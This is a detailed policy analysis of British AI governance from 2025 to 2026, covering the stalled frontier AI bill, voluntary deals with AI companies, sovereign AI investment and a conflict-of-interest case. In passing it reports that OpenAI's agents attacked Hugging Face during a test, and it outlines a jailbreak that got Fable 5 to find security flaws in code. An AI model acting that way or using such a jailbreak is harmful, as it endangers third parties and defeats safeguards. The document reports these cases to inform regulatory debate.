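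Other parliamentarians wanted much more. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September to ban the development of superintelligence, as a first step towards international rules. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government said a ban was not the "right approach" but left open narrower measures on national security. Four days earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) had reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. Peers were calling for an emergency "kill switch", according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026), and a parliamentary committee called that month for a dedicated AI bill.

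Ministers kept the old policy for the time being. Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office on 28 September, repeated that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. Narayan complained that there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

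At Labour's conference Narayan also said that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his reasons: the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission risks a civil lawsuit from the owners. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover the models British people use, which companies mostly train abroad.

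He sounded more willing to legislate two weeks later. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, he promised that "we will legislate wherever necessary." He told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The government would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already going through Parliament, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. It would also study how to identify and report near misses.

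The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the amendment much more broadly. On this reading, the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or data centre could count as a critical supplier, wherever the developer was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its models and impose sanctions if it refused to cooperate. Smith objects that Parliament would have only about a day to examine such broad powers.

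If Smith is right, the amendment is the closest Labour has come to Kyle's bill, though it would reach AI companies only through the essential services that depend on them. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of a statutory power to get access to models among ten gaps in British policy. The others include the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on how companies use models internally, and a power to stop dangerous AI.

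Answering questions from senior MPs on 30 November, Burnham read out a letter in which AISI warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that this seemed to be speeding up development, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham called it "the start of a new conversation about AI". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he wanted an international agreement before a dedicated law at home, and would pursue it through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

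### Why the bill never came

The best-documented reason for the delays of 2025 is that ministers wanted to align with the United States, as both Computing and Tech Monitor reported. The timing fits. But the government had already pulled the bill from the King's Speech, and let months pass without the consultation, before Donald Trump won the November 2024 election.

American pressure also becomes a weaker explanation for the missing bill after 2025. Ministers extended online safety law to cover more of AI even though Washington disliked it. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that talks with Washington were still stuck over those rules and Britain's digital services tax. In June 2026 Trump issued an order on vetting new frontier models, although peers in the Lords disagreed about whether it was compulsory. The order made it somewhat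 easier politically for Starmer's ministers to revive the bill, but they did not. In September Burnham called at the United Nations for global standards on frontier AI, hours after Trump had promised to resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham was willing to disagree with Trump in public but still did not introduce a bill.

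Growth clearly mattered to ministers, but concern about it is a weak objection to this law. TechRepublic cites a Microsoft estimate that taking five more years to roll out AI could cost Britain over £150 billion. Microsoft sells AI, and nothing in Kyle's plan would obviously have caused such a delay. His bill would have put duties on a few very large companies, most of them American, and none on the thousands of British businesses that use AI. A more realistic fear was that those few companies would respond by investing less in Britain or releasing their models there later.

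Copyright can only partly explain why the government set aside the short bill. It gave Kyle a reason to replace that bill with a long one in June 2025, but the government had already delayed the short bill by then. He could have kept copyright and frontier AI separate, as he had originally planned. When Kendall dropped the opt-out, she did not return to the short bill.

The change of ministers in September 2025 probably ended the bill's chances. Kendall had made no promises about it, and within three months she had all but ruled it out. But Kyle had not published even a consultation in his fourteen months in the job, despite a manifesto commitment and a large Commons majority. Most likely, Starmer's government never considered the bill urgent enough to accept any drawbacks for it, so it treated each new difficulty as a good enough reason to wait.

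### Whether Britain should wait

Waiting has some advantages. The leading companies already let AISI test their models, and Tarassenko told the Lords that the institute was the only non-American government body to get Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. A law written in 2024 would also have focused on tests before release, and might have missed some of the dangers that worried MPs by late 2026, such as companies using powerful models internally to build the next ones.

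Britain also depends on foreign models, including for its own defence. Smith points out that researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, which has a broad AI law. Stricter rules may lead companies to delay or withhold more models, though the difference is small and other European laws may account for some of it.

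Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, made a different case against haste. She wanted a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s, followed by detailed proposals for legislation. That is a good reason to take time only if the government uses it, and Harding complained that the government was "doing nothing".

The case for legislating rests mainly on dangers that arise before a model reaches its users. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no employer, hospital or bank was using them, so British regulators had no user to supervise. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told Breese that only the company developing and running such agents could have changed the outcome. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, said that Anthropic had chosen not to release Mythos to the public because of what it could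 do, but that a company that cared more about profit might choose differently.

Most of the arguments for waiting are also arguments against a broad law, but Labour promised a narrow one. The leading companies say they already give AISI access, and a legal duty would prevent them from stopping when it became inconvenient. The duty would probably be popular too. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% of the British public said the government should be able to halt AI products that pose severe risks. The duty would not cover everything on the committee's list, but Parliament could add to it later.

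Burnham is right that Britain cannot control frontier AI alone, since American and Chinese companies build nearly all of it. But a G20 agreement could take years and needs the consent of Trump, who has said he will resist one. Even if Burnham gets an agreement, principles agreed between governments do not bind companies, so Parliament would still have to pass a law.

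## Agreements with AI companies and the turn to sovereign AI

Peter Kyle never got his law on frontier AI, but he reached voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which it would have covered. He wanted their help with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which he had commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford and published in January 2025. Liz Kendall kept the plan and the agreements, but she talked much more than Kyle had about Britain's dependence on a few foreign companies and launched a public fund to invest in British ones.

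### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Clifford had already helped to create AISI and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. His plan made 50 recommendations, and Keir Starmer promised that it would "mainline AI into the veins" of the economy, according to City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* (2026). In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a report on the first year, Kendall wrote that ministers had met 38 of the 50. The main commitments stood as follows in January 2026:

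- Computing power: the government had promised a twentyfold increase by 2030. It opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, in July 2025. Capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs in a year, according to UK government figures, and the target for 2030 is 420. One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second.
- Data centres: it had named five AI Growth Zones, areas where it makes planning permission and electricity easier to get. It credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs.
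- Data: it had given over £100 million to a National Data Library, which is meant to make public-sector data more useful for research and AI.
- Public services: AI was helping to read a third of the health service's chest X-rays.
- British companies: it had set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million.

The score of 38 slightly overstates the government's progress. Naming a growth zone is much easier than building data centres in it, and the progress report lists moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do. Computing capacity had grown tenfold but was only 5% of the 2030 target. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) pointed out that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

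### Kyle's three agreements

Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first agreement on 13 February 2025, the day before Kyle's speech in Munich. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out plans for the two sides to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and for AISI and Anthropic to continue their joint research on what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. It also lists subjects for later work, including science, start-ups, secure supply chains and Anthropic's data on how people use its models.

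The clause on AISI only continued research that had already begun. It did not commit Anthropic to hand over models before release or to act on the testers' findings. The memorandum is not legally binding and includes no funding, targets or deadlines. Kyle's former department later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum.

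Kyle's agreement with Google, announced on 9 July 2025, was mainly about replacing old technology. According to the UK government's *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of 'ball and chain' legacy*, more than a quarter of public sector systems were outdated, and some suppliers had made it too hard for departments to move their data elsewhere. Google Cloud would help departments leave their contracts with these suppliers, and experts from Google DeepMind would help them use new AI tools. Kyle also wanted a better price, arguing that hundreds of public bodies had been negotiating separately with large technology companies, which left each with little bargaining power.

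This agreement did include a target, though Google Cloud would only "aim" to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030. Alliance News' *UK government makes deal with Google for free public services tech* (2025) reported that Google would provide technology free of charge, and that Kyle thought the company could invest hundreds of millions of pounds. The government's press release gives no figure for Google's investment and leaves room for "future commercial agreements". It does not mention AISI or safety research, even though Google DeepMind develops frontier models.

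Free technology can also become expensive, because a department that moves its data to Google's systems and trains its staff on them may find it hard to leave. Kyle was trying to solve this problem. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) warned about the public sector's dependence on a small number of suppliers, naming Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The committee thought the government "worryingly comfortable" with this dependence. It also dismissed as hype the £45 billion a year that ministers hoped to save through digital technology, a figure they had used to promote the Google deal.

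Results that clearly came from the Google agreement are hard to find. The government was already using Google's Gemini model in Extract, a tool that turns councils' planning documents into data, according to ITPro's *The UK government is teaming up with Google Cloud*. But ministers had announced Extract before they made the agreement.

Kyle signed the last of the three agreements, with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 21 July 2025. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is the broadest and vaguest of them. Under it, OpenAI and the government would look for ways to use AI in public services and business, which "may include" justice, defence and education. They might also explore whether OpenAI would take part in AI Growth Zones.

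On safety, OpenAI and the government agreed to work together to understand and reduce the risks of AI. This might include a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, safety research, and work on safeguards. That is more detailed than the Anthropic memorandum, but the agreement did not require any of these measures. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called the result "nebulous and non-committal", and noted that the government remained free to take a better offer from Anthropic.

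The government's own report on the Action Plan's first year does not list any of the three agreements among its achievements.

### Were the agreements too friendly?

Some critics thought Kyle was too close to the companies. The government announced the Google deal at Google's conference in London, and Kyle signed the other two agreements with the companies' chief executives. Critics of the Google deal called it "dangerously naive", according to DESIblitz (2025). They warned that the public sector could come to rely on private technology firms and that politicians would then find those firms harder to regulate.

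Both memorandums are voluntary, leave future purchasing decisions open, and give the company no access to public data, so Kyle had not given up anything that a later minister would need to recover. But a government can become dependent on a company without a binding contract, by building its services around the company's products. The GOV.UK assistant was a small step in that direction.

The agreements also put the department in an awkward position. It wanted the companies to invest in Britain and improve its public services, while AISI, part of the same department, needed their permission to test their models. This gave ministers a reason not to annoy the companies. Kyle's plan to make testing compulsory would have eased the problem.

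### Kendall and the Sovereign AI Unit

Kyle's agreement with OpenAI had described the partnership as a way to build "sovereign AI in the UK", although OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Kendall used the term mostly for British companies and British influence. At Bloomberg in January 2026, she said Britain should not try to outdo the United States or China on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*.

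The Sovereign AI Unit began under Kyle. In its first year it gave researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers and put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium building a dataset for drug discovery. Kendall then turned it into something closer to a venture capital fund that buys stakes in young companies. She launched the new version on 16 April 2026 at Wayve, a British self-driving technology company.

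Kendall explained in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026) that an investment committee decides which companies to back, without interference from ministers. James Wise of the investment firm Balderton Capital chairs the fund. Its first investment was in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure. The fund also signed deals with five companies, giving it a right of first refusal when they next raised money.

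Besides investment, the fund offers its companies free use of Britain's largest supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day, and up to ten free visas for research staff. It can also pay the legal fees of a foreign-registered start-up that wants to become a British company. Kanishka Narayan wrote in a letter that the government would be an early customer for some of these start-ups. A government contract may help them more than a small investment would, because it brings in revenue and makes other customers more willing to buy.

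Independence from ministers should protect the fund from political favouritism, but a committee looking for profitable companies may not choose the ones that would do most to reduce Britain's dependence. The fund is also small by the industry's standards. In August 2026 Anthropic signed a single $45 billion deal for computing power with the British firm Nscale, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

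### The speech at the Royal United Services Institute

Kendall gave her main speech on sovereignty on 28 April 2026 at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60% a year earlier. She did not name the companies or give a source, and the figure does not measure Britain's own dependence or the market for AI models.

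She took sovereignty to mean depending less on others in the areas that mattered most and having more "leverage" over them. She rejected the idea that Britain should make everything itself, and wanted it to become "an indispensable partner" in the world's technology industry. The thinking is that countries will hesitate to cut Britain off if they need something from it.

Kendall hoped to gain some of this leverage through computer chips. She promised an AI hardware plan for June and estimated that 5% of the future AI chip market would be worth $50 billion in revenue. Britain had Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone, and several young chip companies. The government was also putting £100 million into a computing programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, with half of the money going to a laboratory where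 start-ups could test new AI hardware. The plan that followed was worth £1.1 billion and covered chips, computing power, procurement, skills and investment, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

Kendall also wanted Britain to work more closely with other "middle powers", countries with influence but far less than the United States or China. She mentioned existing partnerships with Germany, France, Canada and Japan. She proposed that such countries invest together in parts of the AI industry where they were already strong, and cooperate more on AI security. Her model was a group of 13 countries that already cooperated on quantum technology. The most specific plan was for AISI and its counterparts abroad to publish in July best practice for testing AI models. She did not give a budget or name any projects for the joint investment.

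She was careful not to present any of this as a break with Washington, and said Britain remained committed to its technology deal with the United States. She also attacked calls to pause AI development as a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests, arguing that other countries would carry on and Britain would lose its say. That is a reasonable objection to Britain pausing alone, but not to an international pause.

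Narayan took a similar view of sovereignty. He told a Commons debate on 10 March, published as Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), that it meant having enough "strategic leverage" over a technology to be sure of continued access to what the country needs. Chi Onwurah, who had called the debate, sent him further questions. In his reply of 15 April, Narayan (2026) listed what the government was doing, including the new fund, AISI's research, and the competition regulator's action on Google, Apple and Microsoft. He said public services had to remain secure while "continuing to benefit from access to the frontier".

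Narayan also told Onwurah that the Government Digital Service had set up a team to find out which suppliers public services depended on, and where that dependence was risky. The government had therefore decided to reduce its dependence before it knew the full extent of it. Onwurah said the letter did not contain a "coherent strategy", according to Computer Weekly, which also reported that AWS and Microsoft had almost 80% of the British cloud market.

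### When Washington cut off Fable 5

The policy faced its first serious test on 12 June 2026, about six weeks after Kendall's speech, when British users lost access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, because of an order from the US Department of Commerce. According to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had found a jailbreak, or a way around the model's safeguards. It involved asking the model to read a program's code and point out the security flaws. Anthropic argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people used. The company added a new safeguard, the department withdrew the order on 30 June, and users began to regain access the next day.

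A week later Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026), which used the episode as evidence that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for important technology. It also cited later limits on access to OpenAI's newest models. Presenting the report to the Commons on 9 July, Onwurah said the American decision had proved "that there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

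The committee wanted an overall plan for sovereignty. The previous Conservative government had left a framework for deciding which technologies Britain should own, which it should develop with partners and which it could buy access to. Labour had not mentioned this framework in any of its publications, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). Starmer had refused to publish a list of technologies that needed British investment because he thought it would show hostile countries where Britain was weak.

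The committee replied that Russia and China probably knew this already, while British companies were "in the dark" about what the government wanted them to build. It suggested that ministers share sensitive details in confidence with Parliament's intelligence and security committee. That would allow some scrutiny but would not help a start-up that needs to know what the government will buy. Ministers could publish their investment priorities without explaining every weakness behind them.

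Kendall had partly done this on 8 July, when she told the committee that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and computing power. Onwurah welcomed the clarity. But these are three of the most expensive parts of AI, and Kendall left office less than two weeks later.

The committee also criticised the idea of sovereignty as leverage, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. The Fable 5 affair supports the criticism, because British users lost the model even though Britain had a respected testing institute, close relations with Anthropic and a technology deal with Washington. Leverage might work better in a trade dispute, where each side wants concessions, but it is less likely to help when the American government believes a model is a security risk.

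More British chips and data centres would not have solved this problem either because, as eWeek pointed out, computing power does not guarantee access to frontier models. A British data centre running Fable 5 would have lost it too. A hospital or bank would be safer if it could switch quickly to another supplier, or to an open model it had downloaded and could run on its own computers. Kendall had said in her April speech that open models were rapidly catching up with the frontier, but she raised this as a security concern and did not suggest using them as a backup.

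The interruption lasted less than three weeks, so it was more a warning than a disaster. The government still had no overall plan in October, when its advisers on the Council for Science and Technology called for one. They feared that Britain would become merely a "high-value AI customer", according to Daws (2026) in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*.

### Clifford's job at Anthropic

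Clifford stepped down as Starmer's AI adviser in 2025 but continued to chair ARIA. On 2 September 2026 it became public that Anthropic had appointed him managing director of international affairs, to lead its work with governments outside North America. He planned to remain ARIA's chair. The Next Web reported that ARIA was already an Anthropic customer. ARIA was also running the computing programme that Kendall had presented as part of Britain's route to greater independence.

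The government had known of Clifford's plans for a month. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later explained that officials learned of them on 31 July and assessed the conflict of interest. In August they agreed that he could stay if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use information from ARIA to help the company. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan that the arrangement was a "clear conflict of interest", and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage in this way.

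Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA three days later, saying he did not want his new job to become a distraction, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Nobody accused him of doing anything improper. Anthropic said he had played no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company.

McDonald let him stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that time and had to report to the department every two weeks on how the safeguards were working. McDonald also ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts of interest. His letter described the August assessment but did not reproduce it, and he did not answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious to manage.

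Recusal works well when a conflict affects only a few decisions. But much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, and Anthropic sells AI for almost every purpose, so Clifford would have had to recuse himself often or define the conflict very narrowly. Onwurah was right that he should not have done both jobs, and officials should have seen this in August.

Clifford had written the plan that set out what Britain wanted from AI, and his new job included representing Anthropic to the British government. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, argued that British start-ups would now have to compete with a well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion. The former prime minister Rishi Sunak had already taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft, and the former chancellor George Osborne was already working for OpenAI. Tom Brake of the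 campaign group Unlock Democracy warned that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution.
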